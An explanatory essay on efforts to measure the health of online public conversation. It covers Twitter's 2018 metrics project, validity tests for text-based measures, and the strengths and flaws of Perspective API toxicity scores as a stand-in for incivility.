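# Measuring the health of public conversation, and whether the measures can be optimized

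## What is a healthy public conversation, and what would it take to measure one?

Public conversation is discussion of shared affairs among people who mostly do not know each other. It takes place in newspapers, on talk radio and, for the past two decades, on social media. People have long judged it by informal standards, such as whether speakers insult each other, listen to each other and argue from the same facts. Since 2018 platforms and researchers have tried to turn those standards into numbers that a computer can calculate from text, some to track how a conversation is going and others to steer feeds and AI systems.

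"Health" is a metaphor here with no definition of its own, so researchers mostly borrow one from deliberative theory, which treats discussion among citizens as the foundation of democratic life. *Textual indicators of deliberative dialogue*, a systematic review of text-based measures, lists the theory's criteria for good online dialogue: it should be civil, rational, constructive, equal and interactive, and should serve the common good. But *Beyond Digital "Echo Chambers"* (Hada, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) notes that scholars also judge the media by competing models of democracy, including liberal, participatory and critical ones. An angry protest hashtag might seem unhealthy to a deliberative theorist but healthy to someone who thinks public speech exists to challenge the powerful. Data can't settle that disagreement, so anyone who builds a measure has to take a side in it, knowingly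 or not.

### Cortico's four questions and Twitter's call for help

The question became practical on 1 March 2018. On that day Cortico, a nonprofit with ties to the MIT Media Lab, published a short plan. Roy, Yi and Stevens (2018), in *Measuring The Health of Our Public Conversations*, wrote that studies of rumours and political tribalism around the 2016 US election had led them to think that data from social and broadcast media could reveal the health of the public sphere. They proposed four indicators:

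- Shared attention: do people talk about the same topics?
- Shared reality: do they work from the same facts?
- Variety: do they meet different opinions that rest on those shared facts?
- Receptivity: are they open and civil toward opinions they do not hold, and do they listen?

These are good questions, but they need more work before they can serve as measures. Cortico's definition of variety presupposes shared reality, so computing it would require first deciding which opinions rest on facts. Receptivity covers several qualities, and a person can easily show one without another. Someone can swear at an opponent and still answer the argument, or politely ignore it.

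Also on 1 March, Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, committed the company to increasing the "collective health, openness, and civility of public conversation" and to answering publicly for its progress (Fortune, 2018). He conceded that Twitter had not foreseen the harm that abuse, bots and divisive echo chambers would do. He said the company had until then mostly removed content that broke its terms and had built no systematic way to encourage better debate (Axios, *Twitter wants to measure how its platform affects its users*, 2018). He argued that to improve something, "you have to be able to measure it".

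Twitter then asked outside experts for proposals, due by 13 April. It offered winners an unrestricted gift to their institutions, direct collaboration with its staff, and access to public data only, and it kept the right to cancel at any time. In the request, Twitter credited Cortico with having "developed four indicators", though Cortico had only named them and said it was beginning to develop them. A year later, Cardiff University's *Good Conversation* (2019) described the same four indicators as Dorsey's "metrics". They became the best-known framework in this field, but Cortico never built an instrument to measure them. In an update of May 2023, it stated that it had never worked on health metrics because it had decided that building alternatives to social media would serve its mission better.

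Twitter also used the word "health" inconsistently. In one statement, preserved in the National Security Archive, it defined health as its overall effort to reduce malicious activity such as spam, fake accounts and malicious automation. A platform could score very well by that definition even if all its conversations were bitter arguments between real people.

### What the Twitter project delivered

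More than 230 proposals arrived. By Twitter's account its reviewers cut them to 50, then to 16 semifinalists, and in July 2018 announced two winners. One team, under the Oxford psychologist Miles Hewstone, planned to study whether contact between people of different backgrounds on Twitter reduces prejudice. It meant to adapt text classifiers for positive sentiment, cooperative emotion and "integrative complexity", which is reasoning that takes in several perspectives at once. The other team, under the political scientist Rebekah Tromble, then at Leiden University, planned four metrics. MilaNLP's *Twitter Healthy Conversations*, a project page from the Bocconi University research group that took part, defines them:

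- Mutual recognition: how far people on opposing sides acknowledge and engage with each other's claims.
- Diversity of perspectives: the range of claims on the platform, how likely users are to encounter unfamiliar ones, and how polarized the debate is.
- Incivility: speech that breaks norms of politeness, profanity for instance.
- Intolerance: attacks on people or groups that threaten their freedom or equal standing.

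Like Cortico's list, this one includes variety, but it splits receptivity into parts and omits shared attention and shared reality. The project meant to measure the health of Twitter's conversations would therefore not have examined whether the people in them agreed on any facts.

Times Higher Education's *Threatened scholars* reported that, within hours of the announcement, critics dug up tweets in which team members had attacked President Trump. The critics took these as a sign that the project would lead Twitter to censor conservatives, and they saw a "health" metric as a political instrument, whatever its technical merits. Tens of thousands of hostile messages followed, and police stepped up patrols around Tromble's house.

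Getting the data was even harder. The Oxford-led team had dropped out by March 2019 because it and Twitter could not agree on how the team would receive the data, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Silicon Valley's Stonewalling* (2019). A Twitter spokesman confirmed in that December 2019 article that the Leiden-led team had received no data either, about seventeen months after winning. The problems were due partly to caution after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm had exploited Facebook users' data, and partly to new European privacy law. But Twitter also seems to have had no process for handing over the data it had promised.

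Researchers did eventually get some data. Hada and colleagues collected tweets in early 2020 through Twitter's Enterprise interface, a high-volume data service, and a companion dataset drew on over 150 million tweets from 2020 and 2021. In the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *The Future of Politics on Twitter* (March 2021), Tromble, by then at George Washington University, still described "a lot of frustrating stops and starts", but also real improvement in recent months. To rebuild whole conversations from single tweets, Hada and colleagues used Twitter's interface for academic research, whose rate limits they called a major bottleneck. Deleted and private tweets also left gaps, which split 63 percent of their conversations about immigration into disconnected pieces.

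The team published most of its work on the metrics in two papers. Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Just Hate*, released 40,136 labelled tweets about immigration and classifiers for incivility and intolerance. Hada and colleagues built two measures of viewpoint diversity and counted how often opposing claims met in replies, which is the closest either paper comes to measuring mutual recognition. The team had also proposed to study how the four phenomena affect users, but neither paper does so. Without such a study, a metric can describe a conversation, but there is no way to tell whether a change in the score would benefit anyone. *Beyond Hate* (2026) builds on this work by extending the distinction between incivility and intolerance to the moderation of content that is not only text.

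There appears to be no public statement that Twitter ever used any of the four metrics in its product. Leiden University's *Rebekah Tromble to lead Twitter-funded research team on online discussions* said the results would help inform Twitter's policies. When the winners were announced, The Next Web complained that Twitter had not disclosed what, if anything, it could do with the findings. In 2023 Twitter published much of its recommendation code but withheld code that bore on user safety, so a metric's absence from the release is weak evidence that Twitter didn't use it. In the accompanying repository, Twitter describes two models of its own, one for toxic tweets, such as insults that its rules allow, and one for abusive tweets that break its rules, such as hate speech. This split somewhat resembles the distinction between incivility and intolerance, but nothing in the description connects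 it to the Leiden-led team.

### From a contested word to a score

Between a word like "health" and a number lie several steps, and one tweet from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues is enough to show them. Its author distrusts dead liberal voters and "illegals voting for more handouts", and signs off with "Screw them lib frauds". (The researchers altered the wording slightly to protect privacy.)

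Somebody first has to choose which part of the contested concept to measure. The tweet scores badly on receptivity. It may score rather well on shared attention, since its author is talking about what many other people are talking about. Its score on shared reality depends on the claim that dead people vote, not on its tone. An index of "health" that averaged these measures would give the tweet a middling score, and nobody could work out the reasons for it.

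The chosen part then needs a definition of what it includes and excludes. An abstract quality defined this way is called a construct. Bianchi and colleagues treated incivility and intolerance as separate constructs and divided each into observable kinds. Incivility included profanity, insults, outrage and character assassination, while intolerance included discrimination and hostility.

Next comes the instrument, the procedure that turns a text into data. Here, ten trained undergraduates in Britain and the United States labelled tweets by a codebook and met to resolve every disagreement. The researchers then trained language models to imitate the resulting labels. The best model reached an average F1 of 0.77 across the labels, where F1 is a score that balances missed cases against false alarms and 1 is perfect. The researchers also changed the constructs for practical reasons. The codebook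 originally had separate labels for hateful speech, dehumanization, serious threats or harassment, and threats to democracy, but each was so rare that the team merged them into "hostility". The researchers acknowledge that annotators might have judged differently had they looked for hostility from the start.

The last step is to turn the labels into a score. The tweet about "lib frauds" received all four incivility labels and the discrimination label. To score a whole conversation, one would calculate the share of its tweets that carry each label, but that share is misleading if the sample is not representative. About 26 percent of the tweets in the dataset carry the discrimination label, but the rate for immigration tweets in general can't be read from this figure. Intolerant tweets are scarce, so the researchers used an automatic toxicity detector to fill about 60 percent of the sample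 with tweets that were likely to be intolerant.

### The tests a measure has to pass

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named after. Researchers have to argue for it from several kinds of evidence, because no single statistic establishes it. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns the usual kinds of evidence into a checklist for measures computed from text. A proxy is a quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about. According to the paper, researchers in the field commonly name a convenient quantity after a social quality without showing that the two go together, and the title refers to this habit.

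A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated. For human coders, this means agreeing more often than they would by chance. Bianchi and colleagues required a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.68 before full annotation began, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To test software, researchers can make small, defensible changes, such as swapping one language model for a closely related one, and check whether the scores hold. Reliability is necessary but proves little on its own, because a measure can be consistently wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy.

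A measure has content validity if it covers the whole construct and nothing else. An incivility detector that only picked up swear words would fail this test, since most insults contain none. Li and colleagues recommend that experts check the definition, then read the texts with the highest, middling and lowest scores and identify which cues seem to drive the result.

Convergent validity is the degree to which a score agrees with an independent measure of the same construct, such as expert ratings. Researchers usually measure this agreement with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means the two measures rise and fall together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relation. Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that 0.1 is small, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 or more large. Even a large correlation can mislead. For example, a toxicity score may agree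 with human raters simply because the raters and the software both mark African American English as toxic.

Discriminant validity addresses that danger, by asking whether the score really tracks the construct and not something that travels with it. Li and colleagues treat it as the most diagnostic test, and they give a formal reason. Every text reflects the quality of interest, c, along with everything else about it, z: topic, length, dialect, style. Many measures convert texts into embeddings, lists of numbers arranged so that similar texts lie close together, and then interpret the distance between two texts as a social quality. Suppose an ideal embedding kept c and z neatly apart. The squared distance between texts i and j would still be

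‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

and a large total could come entirely from the second term. Two discussions might look far apart in viewpoint because one concerned asylum and the other student visas. Real embeddings are worse than the ideal one, since they mix c with z, and training on unlabelled text alone gives no guarantee of separating them.

The remedy is a two-stage check. The first stage predicts the score from z alone. If topic and length predict it well, the measure may be a topic detector. The second stage tests whether adding the score to z improves the prediction of human labels. Li and colleagues tried this on a detector of gratitude in online comments. The detector was stable, with an agreement of 0.85 across eight variants, but a set of "topic" variables accounted for about 78 percent of the variation in its scores, against 2 percent for length and style. Adding the score to those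 variables improved the prediction of human labels only from 0.966 to 0.983, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

This result is perhaps less damning than it looks. The "topic" block came from word frequencies, which almost certainly include "thanks" and "thank you", the words people use to express gratitude. So the nuisance variables had probably absorbed part of the construct. The discriminant test is only as good as the decision about what belongs in z, and that decision will be hard for a construct like incivility, which is largely a matter of word choice.

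A score has predictive validity if it is related to an outcome that matters outside the text. In research on public conversation, that outcome is often affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Surveys measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which respondents rate each group from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50 degrees.

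Researchers judge the size of a change in such a gap by comparing it with the standard deviation, which is roughly how far individuals typically are from the average. Suppose people's gaps have a standard deviation of 25 degrees and an intervention narrows the average gap by 5 degrees. The effect is 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered small, while 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Researchers use the same scale to report how well a score separates texts that everyone agrees are high on a quality from those everyone agrees are low, a check called known-groups validity.

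The last thing to examine is what happens to people once an institution acts on the score. The checklist of Li and colleagues has no card for these consequences. In Wood's *Twitter hires social scientists to help figure out our conversation problem* (2019), a radio interview, Tromble stressed that the Leiden-led team's metrics would describe whole conversations and would not let Twitter flag or remove single tweets. Tromble also said that the team was not privy to Twitter's thinking about how to apply them. But the classifiers that Bianchi and colleagues later released label tweets one at a time, which is necessary for counting labels across a conversation, and their paper mentions content moderation as a use. Anyone with the software can use it on one person's tweets. Tromble said in the same interview that swearing, and even some name-calling, can help people's voices break through. A platform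 that suppressed every tweet with a high incivility score would silence those people too, even if the score were accurate.

Li and colleagues examined the evidence that 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 gave for their proposed text-based measures of social qualities, including hate, political bias, moral sentiment and solidarity. The counts show how many papers gave each kind of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | None | Partial | Full |
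|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Definition of the construct | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Content validity | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Convergent validity | 4 | 12 | 1 |
| Predictive validity | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Discriminant validity | 6 | 11 | 0 |
| Isolation from confounding factors | 3 | 14 | 0 |

Researchers in this sample mostly showed that their measures were stable, and seldom showed that the measures captured the right thing. One paper earned full marks for both convergent and predictive validity. It measures conversational uptake, which is how much a teacher builds on what a student has just said, and links the score to outcomes such as satisfaction with the teaching.

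The audit records only what papers report, so it may miss checks that researchers ran but didn't report. Li and colleagues report no second coder and no agreement figure, so the audit would fail its own reliability test. It also seems to apply its standards inconsistently in places. Full marks for convergent validity are supposed to require an independent gold standard, but the uptake paper received full marks for agreement with "indicators expected to track uptake". These weaknesses don't overturn the poor result for discriminant validity, where a more lenient coder would have had to raise papers' scores from zero. The checklist is a fair way to assess measures of public conversation, as long as readers don't treat a missing test as a failed one.

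The Leiden-led team's classifiers do about as well by that standard as others in the field. They have careful definitions and good reliability. There is partial evidence of convergence, since models trained on the new labels also did respectably on two existing hate-detection tests that define hate somewhat differently. There is also some sign that the labels are distinct, because older hate detectors picked up discrimination but largely missed incivility. Bianchi and colleagues report no test of whether topic or dialect drives the scores, and no link between the scores and any outcome outside the tweets.

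### Describing is one standard, optimizing another

Raising a measurement doesn't necessarily improve the thing being measured, even if Dorsey is right that one must measure a thing to improve it. A measure can be good enough to describe a conversation but far from good enough to optimize one.

Suppose an incivility score is too high for many comments and too low for many others, in equal measure. Averaged over a million comments, the errors largely cancel, and a weekly trend line could be quite trustworthy. But if a feed favours the comments with the lowest scores, it will select a disproportionate number whose scores are too low, and averaging no longer helps. People then adapt. Whoever wrote the tweet about dead voters could delete "Screw them lib frauds" and probably shed most of the incivility labels while leaving the accusation against "illegals" intact. Goodhart's law is the name for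 this tendency of a measure to stop tracking its construct once someone makes it a target.

We therefore need to ask separately whether each measure is valid, whether optimizing it helps, and whether it would still work after people and machines adapted to it. The tests that Li and colleagues set out concern validity. Even if a measure passed them all, it would have been tested only on texts whose writers had no reason to care about the score.

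## Does a toxicity score measure incivility?

Training coders to recognize incivility, as the Leiden-led team did, is slow and expensive, so many researchers have used a ready-made score instead. Since 2017 Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has run Perspective API, a free service that scores how "toxic" a text is from 0 to 1. By 2021 it was handling 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times had built it into their comment systems. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that use or study it, and call it the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. Jigsaw will switch it off on 31 December 2026.

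Much of this research treats toxicity and incivility as the same thing. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024), a study of US legislators, uses toxicity scores to assess civility and describes this as common practice. *Distorting Prism of Social Media* (2021) defines toxic comments as uncivil ones, including insults and racist terms. Whether a toxicity score is a sound measure of incivility depends on how Jigsaw computes it.

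### How a comment becomes a number

*The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces Jigsaw's toxicity project to a meeting between its staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the world of video games. Jigsaw concluded that abuse silences people and included that effect in its definition of toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably drive someone out of a discussion. Taken literally, the definition requires a comment to be rude or unreasonable and also likely to make someone leave.

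To get training data, Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments, including many from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. At least ten workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation it came from. Their instructions defined a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely" to make a user leave. Because of the word "or", which the published definition lacks, a rude comment counts even if it would drive nobody away. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model was therefore trained on labels that don't match the definition its users read. The raters also had to guess whether a comment would make someone leave, since nobody observed whether anyone did.

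ModsysML's *Google*, a page that reproduces parts of Jigsaw's documentation, describes a simpler scheme in which three to ten raters mark each comment as toxic or not. The label is the share who marked it toxic, so if six out of ten do, the label is 0.6.

Jigsaw then trains a neural network to predict the labels from the comment's text alone. The network has no information about who wrote the comment, whom it addresses or what it replies to, so an insult between old friends gets the same score as the same words from a stranger. Hartmann and colleagues add that the system scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit that the published documentation omits.

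### What a score of 0.9 means

As Rieder and Skop stress, a toxicity score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic. It doesn't measure severity, so a comment scored 0.9 isn't necessarily much nastier than one scored 0.6. A mild insult that everyone recognizes can score higher than a veiled threat.

According to Jigsaw's documentation, a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues dispute this because Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and hardly any real conversation has that proportion.

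A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 0.9 really does mean a 90 percent chance of toxicity in the half-toxic dataset. The odds are then 9 to 1. Now apply the same model to a forum where only 5 percent of comments are toxic, so that the odds before reading a comment are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. For a comment that scores 0.9, the odds become

9/1 × 1/19 = 9/19

which is a probability of about 32 percent. If 1 percent of comments are toxic, it is about 8 percent. The calculation assumes that toxic and harmless comments in the forum otherwise resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, so the exact figures will be wrong in practice. But it does mean that nobody can read an average score of 0.15 as "15 percent of this conversation is toxic".

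To count toxic comments, researchers have to choose a threshold. The documentation suggests 0.7 or 0.9 for studies of harassment, and 0.9 or 0.95 for filtering data. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to a comment system for news sites, gives a default of 0.8. Someone whose comment scores above the threshold gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the comment is still above the threshold, it goes to a human moderator.

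Lowering the threshold catches more toxic comments but also flags more harmless ones. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the tool flags, and precision is the share of flagged comments that are toxic. *Characterizing Twitter Users Who Engage in Adversarial Interactions against Political Candidates* (2020) reports high precision at 0.7 but warns that recall may be low for some kinds of attack, and it checks its trends at other thresholds. For *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), the researchers paid people to label randomly selected tweets, used 600 of them to choose a threshold and tested it on the rest. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* also relies on hand-labelled posts and settles on 0.82, but for Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. At that threshold, 0.8 percent of the legislators' tweets count as uncivil. These papers chose their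 thresholds carefully, but Hartmann and colleagues found that researchers often chose one without justifying or even reporting it.

### Checking the score against human judgement

The most direct test of the substitution comes from Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), in *Incivility or Invalidity?*. They compared Perspective's scores for tweets by members of Congress with human coding of the same tweets for political incivility. They considered every possible threshold, and the best result, as Hartmann and colleagues report it, was an F1 of 0.33. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one figure:

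F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. An F1 of 0.33 could mean that both are about one third, in which case two thirds of the flagged tweets are civil and two thirds of the uncivil tweets go unflagged. It could also mean a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.2, which would make the tool good for finding examples of incivility but nearly useless for counting it. Hartmann and colleagues report only the F1 score, not precision and recall separately.

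The F1 of 0.33 also depends on how rare incivility was in the sample. A threshold of zero flags every tweet, so recall is 1 and precision equals the share of tweets that are uncivil. If that share were 20 percent, F1 would be 0.33 even if the model couldn't tell civil tweets from uncivil ones. Since no threshold did better than 0.33, uncivil tweets can't have made up much more than a fifth of the sample. A high F1 is harder to reach when incivility is rare, so 0.33 shouldn't be compared directly with the average of 0.77 that Bianchi and colleagues obtained on a sample they had deliberately stocked with intolerant tweets. Still, 0.33 was the best score at any threshold, and finding that threshold required knowing which tweets were uncivil. A researcher who used the documentation's suggested threshold of 0.7 could not have done better on those tweets.

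Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, show where such errors come from. They used 51 transcripts of PBS NewsHour, MSNBC's The Rachel Maddow Show and Fox News's Hannity from February 2019. A student marked passages that seemed notably civil or uncivil, and the team cut out 219 snippets of about 200 words, some around those passages and some at random. Two other students rated each snippet from 1 to 10 on four scales, such as polite to rude and calm to agitated, without knowing why it had been chosen. The pairs of raters agreed well, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.86.

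Perspective's scores correlated at 0.51 with the human ratings of the snippets. For whole transcripts, the correlation between the number of passages a person marked as uncivil and the number of turns Perspective scored at 0.5 or more was only 0.29. A correlation of 0.51 is large by the rule of thumb that Li and colleagues cite, but Perspective still put the programmes in the wrong order. People rated Hannity the least civil, then Maddow, then PBS, with significant differences between each pair. Perspective also rated Hannity the least civil, but it rated PBS as significantly less civil than Maddow.

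The reason was largely sarcasm. In one MSNBC snippet, the speaker mocked the White House by asking whether anything was ever settled there before the programme Fox & Friends announced it. Human raters gave it 7.5 out of 10 for incivility, and Perspective gave it 0.12. The incivility on Hannity was more like online comments, with name-calling and labels for individuals, and Perspective's scores did rise with the human ratings there. For snippets that people rated below 6, Perspective's scores were hardly related to the ratings.

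Averaging over many texts didn't cancel the errors, because they depended on each programme's style. The scores were too low for the sarcastic MSNBC programme and too high for PBS. This is a small study of spoken television, and Jigsaw built its tool for written comments. The limit of 501 characters may also have made the scores less accurate, since 200 words run to more than twice that. But sarcasm isn't limited to MSNBC, and the same error could affect any comparison between communities that are rude in different ways.

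Small differences between average scores deserve particular suspicion. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F*** You Biden*, scored 261,501 posts on X from the 2024 US election campaign and about 2.4 million replies. Republican-leaning posts were more toxic than Democratic-leaning ones, with median scores of 0.144 and 0.129. The difference was highly statistically significant, but almost any difference would be with so many posts. The effect size was 0.014, which means a randomly chosen Republican-leaning post outscores a randomly chosen Democratic-leaning one about 50.7 percent of the time. Both medians are in the range where Hede and colleagues found the scores least informative, so I would not conclude anything about the two parties' manners from this difference.

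Trends are harder to dismiss, because a tool that misses the same proportion of uncivil tweets every year can still measure the trend correctly. *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (Frimer, Aujla and colleagues, 2022) applied Perspective to all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and found a 23 percent increase in incivility over a decade. But if politicians switched from sarcasm to insults, Perspective would register a rise in incivility when only the style had changed, so it is safer to conclude only that congressional tweets became more openly rude.

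### Rude but harmless, polite but intolerant

A perfect detector of rudeness would still miss much of what people worry about in public conversation. The communication scholar Zizi Papacharissi argued in 2004 that bad manners are different from threats to democracy, and used "incivility" only for the threats. Patrícia Rossini, a member of the Leiden-led team, later made a similar distinction but called the bad manners "incivility" and the threats "intolerance", as the team does in its labels.

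Rudeness and harm can each occur without the other. The documentation for Discourse, a program for running online forums, gives "I f*****g love you man" as an example of a post that Perspective's standard model flags at the default threshold. The post breaks a norm of politeness but harms nobody. The sentence "The newcomers in our town are charming people, but they should never have the right to vote" contains no insult or profanity for a classifier to detect, yet it proposes denying a whole group of people a say in how they are governed.

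*Quantifying the Spread of Online Incivility in Brazilian Politics* (Zhang, Amsler and colleagues, 2025) depicts toxicity as overlapping with both rudeness and intolerance. Perspective offers separate scores for insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity, and Jigsaw later added experimental "bridging attributes" for desirable qualities. But Jigsaw defines each toxic attribute in a single sentence and doesn't explain how they relate to one another, and researchers have mostly used the overall toxicity score.

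A single toxicity score can hide differences between kinds of incivility. Zhang and colleagues trained four classifiers, for impoliteness, violent rhetoric, hate speech and stereotyping, and threats to democratic institutions. They ran them on about five million tweets that political influencers posted around Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Impoliteness surged before the voting, whereas the other three rose mainly during or after violence by the extreme right. In the texts coders first labelled, about 27 percent were impolite, 6 percent contained hate speech or stereotypes, 6 percent threatened democratic institutions and 1.5 percent contained violent rhetoric. An index that added these together would mostly measure impoliteness, so it would peak in an ordinary campaign and might barely move when something worse happened.

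Even with finer categories, a tweet that quotes a threat in order to condemn it can count as spreading the threat. Zhang and colleagues found that left-leaning people spread most of the uncivil content, but many of them appeared to be responding to uncivil behaviour by the other side.

### Whose speech gets a high score

Toxicity scores respond to a comment's topic as well as its tone, which is a failure of discriminant validity in Li and colleagues' terms. In the training data, comments about frequently attacked groups are disproportionately abusive, so the model learned to associate words such as "black", "muslim" and "gay" with toxicity. In Jigsaw's own early tests, "I am a gay man" was scored as toxic. Replacing "newcomers" with "Muslims" in the earlier sentence would probably raise its score because of the same association.

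Jigsaw reported the problem and tried to fix it. Its researchers added Wikipedia articles containing any of 51 identity terms to the training data as examples of non-toxic text, until those terms were no more associated with toxic comments than other words were. They then tested the model on template sentences with different identity terms swapped in. The fix worked for those terms in those templates, but Hede and colleagues tried other templates and found the bias still there. They also cite earlier work in which "I am a blind person" scored significantly higher for toxicity than "I am a tall person". This matters for measuring political conversation because a debate about immigration or gay marriage can hardly avoid identity terms. Such a debate may score as less civil than one about road repairs even if the participants behave equally well.

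Perspective disproportionately flags African American English and slurs that members of a group have reclaimed, according to the studies that Hartmann and colleagues review. It also misses hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognize. The errors extend across languages. In one test, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender* (Nakka, 2025) found significant racial and gender discrepancies in how well the tool performs in research on abuse of American politicians.

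Some of this disagreement comes from differences among readers. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A score that predicts what "a reader" would think has to average over these groups, and the average depends on who rated the comments. Jigsaw hasn't documented who its raters were, so outsiders can measure the score's bias against a dialect but can't tell whether it came from the raters, their instructions or the selection of texts.

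One remedy is to keep the individual ratings. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) relabelled 1,983 posts from a Jigsaw dataset and found that five ratings per post were enough to show meaningful patterns of disagreement and help distinguish them from mistakes. A classifier trained on such data could indicate that readers disagree about a comment, which a score of 0.5 does not show.

### Do toxic comments drive people away?

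Jigsaw's definition rests on a claim about behaviour, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. Jigsaw cited a Pew Research Center finding that 27 percent of American internet users had chosen not to post something after seeing someone else being harassed. That is a serious harm, but the figure is self-reported, and harassment is worse than most of what Perspective flags.

Hartmann and colleagues cite other findings that count against the claim. On Facebook and Twitter, hostility toward the other political side was the strongest predictor of sharing. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* found that toxic conversations had larger, wider and deeper reply trees than other conversations. In a field experiment, people whose feeds hid toxic posts spent less time on social media.

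I don't think this refutes Jigsaw's premise, because the two sets of findings are partly about different people. Someone who reads a nasty exchange and decides not to reply doesn't appear in the reply tree, while people who stay to argue make it bigger. Divisive topics may also make threads both longer and more toxic, without either causing the other. The experiment is stronger evidence, but it measured time spent on a site, not participation in a discussion. The findings do rule out the idea that a toxic comment has one typical effect on everyone, which defining toxicity in terms of "leaving" depends on. Zhang and colleagues also point to studies in which incivility encouraged political participation and helped marginalized groups express disagreement.

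*Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2025) analysed 89.6 million tweets from 43,151 politically engaged American accounts in 2022. The best predictor of an account's toxicity was the toxicity of the accounts it interacted with. Accounts that engaged with a wider range of political views also posted more toxic tweets, while their own position on the political spectrum made little difference. These correlations can't show that contact with opponents makes people rude, but they do suggest that a platform could lower its average toxicity score by keeping opponents apart, which few people would call an improvement in the conversation.

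### The case for using it anyway

Perspective was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages. It could handle volumes that nobody could have coded by hand, such as 1.3 million congressional tweets or 500 million requests a day. It was also a sensible tool for its original purpose. A moderator with thousands of comments to review can reasonably start with the highest-scoring ones, and a wrong score wastes a few seconds. Jigsaw itself advised against fully automated moderation.

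The obvious alternatives to Perspective were often worse. Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which Perspective did very poorly at detecting hate speech under realistic conditions but still beat models built by academics. They also concede that its faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published model descriptions, training data and its own bias tests. Without similar disclosures, nobody can check whether closed competitors are just as bad.

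Using the same instrument also lets researchers compare results across studies, but only if the instrument stays the same. Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time without letting users fix a version, and it did not announce every update. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic text. About 10,000 prompts that had counted as toxic no longer did, and 232 that had not counted as toxic now did. The number of toxic prompts fell by a net 49 percent, although the texts had not changed. The rescoring also reordered the 37 language models on a widely used toxicity benchmark. A researcher who scored each year's comments in that year could therefore have reported an improvement in public conversation that came entirely from a software update. Frimer and colleagues would have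 avoided this problem if they scored all their tweets at about the same time.

AI developers deepened the dependence on Perspective. Of the papers in the review, 29 used it to filter training text for language models and 61 used it to evaluate models or their outputs. Its mistakes are hard to detect when it does both jobs. If Perspective wrongly removes African American English from the training text, the resulting model will be worse at understanding that dialect, but the model's toxicity score from Perspective will not show this.

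### What newer classifiers change

Beating Perspective on a benchmark is no longer difficult. Hanley and Durumeric trained an open classifier, built on the language model DeBERTa, that was more accurate than Perspective and several large language models on Civil Comments, a standard set of labelled news comments. But Jigsaw had those comments labelled under its own scheme, so higher accuracy means closer agreement with Jigsaw's raters, not a better measure of incivility. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was also trained on Jigsaw's labels, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's intent.

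More promisingly, researchers can now give a large language model their own definition of incivility. Motte, in a study of all tweets by members of Congress from June 2017 to December 2022, used Perspective's score as the main measure but also had a language model code each tweet using a definition of uncivil political speech that explicitly excludes respectful criticism. Open "guard" models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma also take their definition from a written prompt. This approach addresses the mismatch that Gervais and colleagues exposed, because researchers can ask for incivility instead of relying on a score for something else. They still need to check the answers against human coders, and a small change in the prompt can change the construct being measured. They also need to report the exact prompt and model version, or they will repeat the problem of silent retraining.

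More specific labels can help detect what Perspective missed. *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) describes a public dataset with separate labels for sarcasm, hostility, condescension, dismissiveness, antagonism and unfair generalization, plus an overall judgement of whether each comment belongs in a healthy conversation. Hede and colleagues would have needed a sarcasm label for MSNBC. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers go further toward detecting intolerance, but Perspective was used to find some of their training examples, so their training data may have included fewer of the posts it tends to miss.

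### After the shutdown

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives falling demand for a standalone tool as one reason for closing the service, and offers no help with migration. Until now, researchers could rescore the texts from an old study to check whether the scores had changed, as they often would have because of retraining. Once the service stops, this will no longer be possible.

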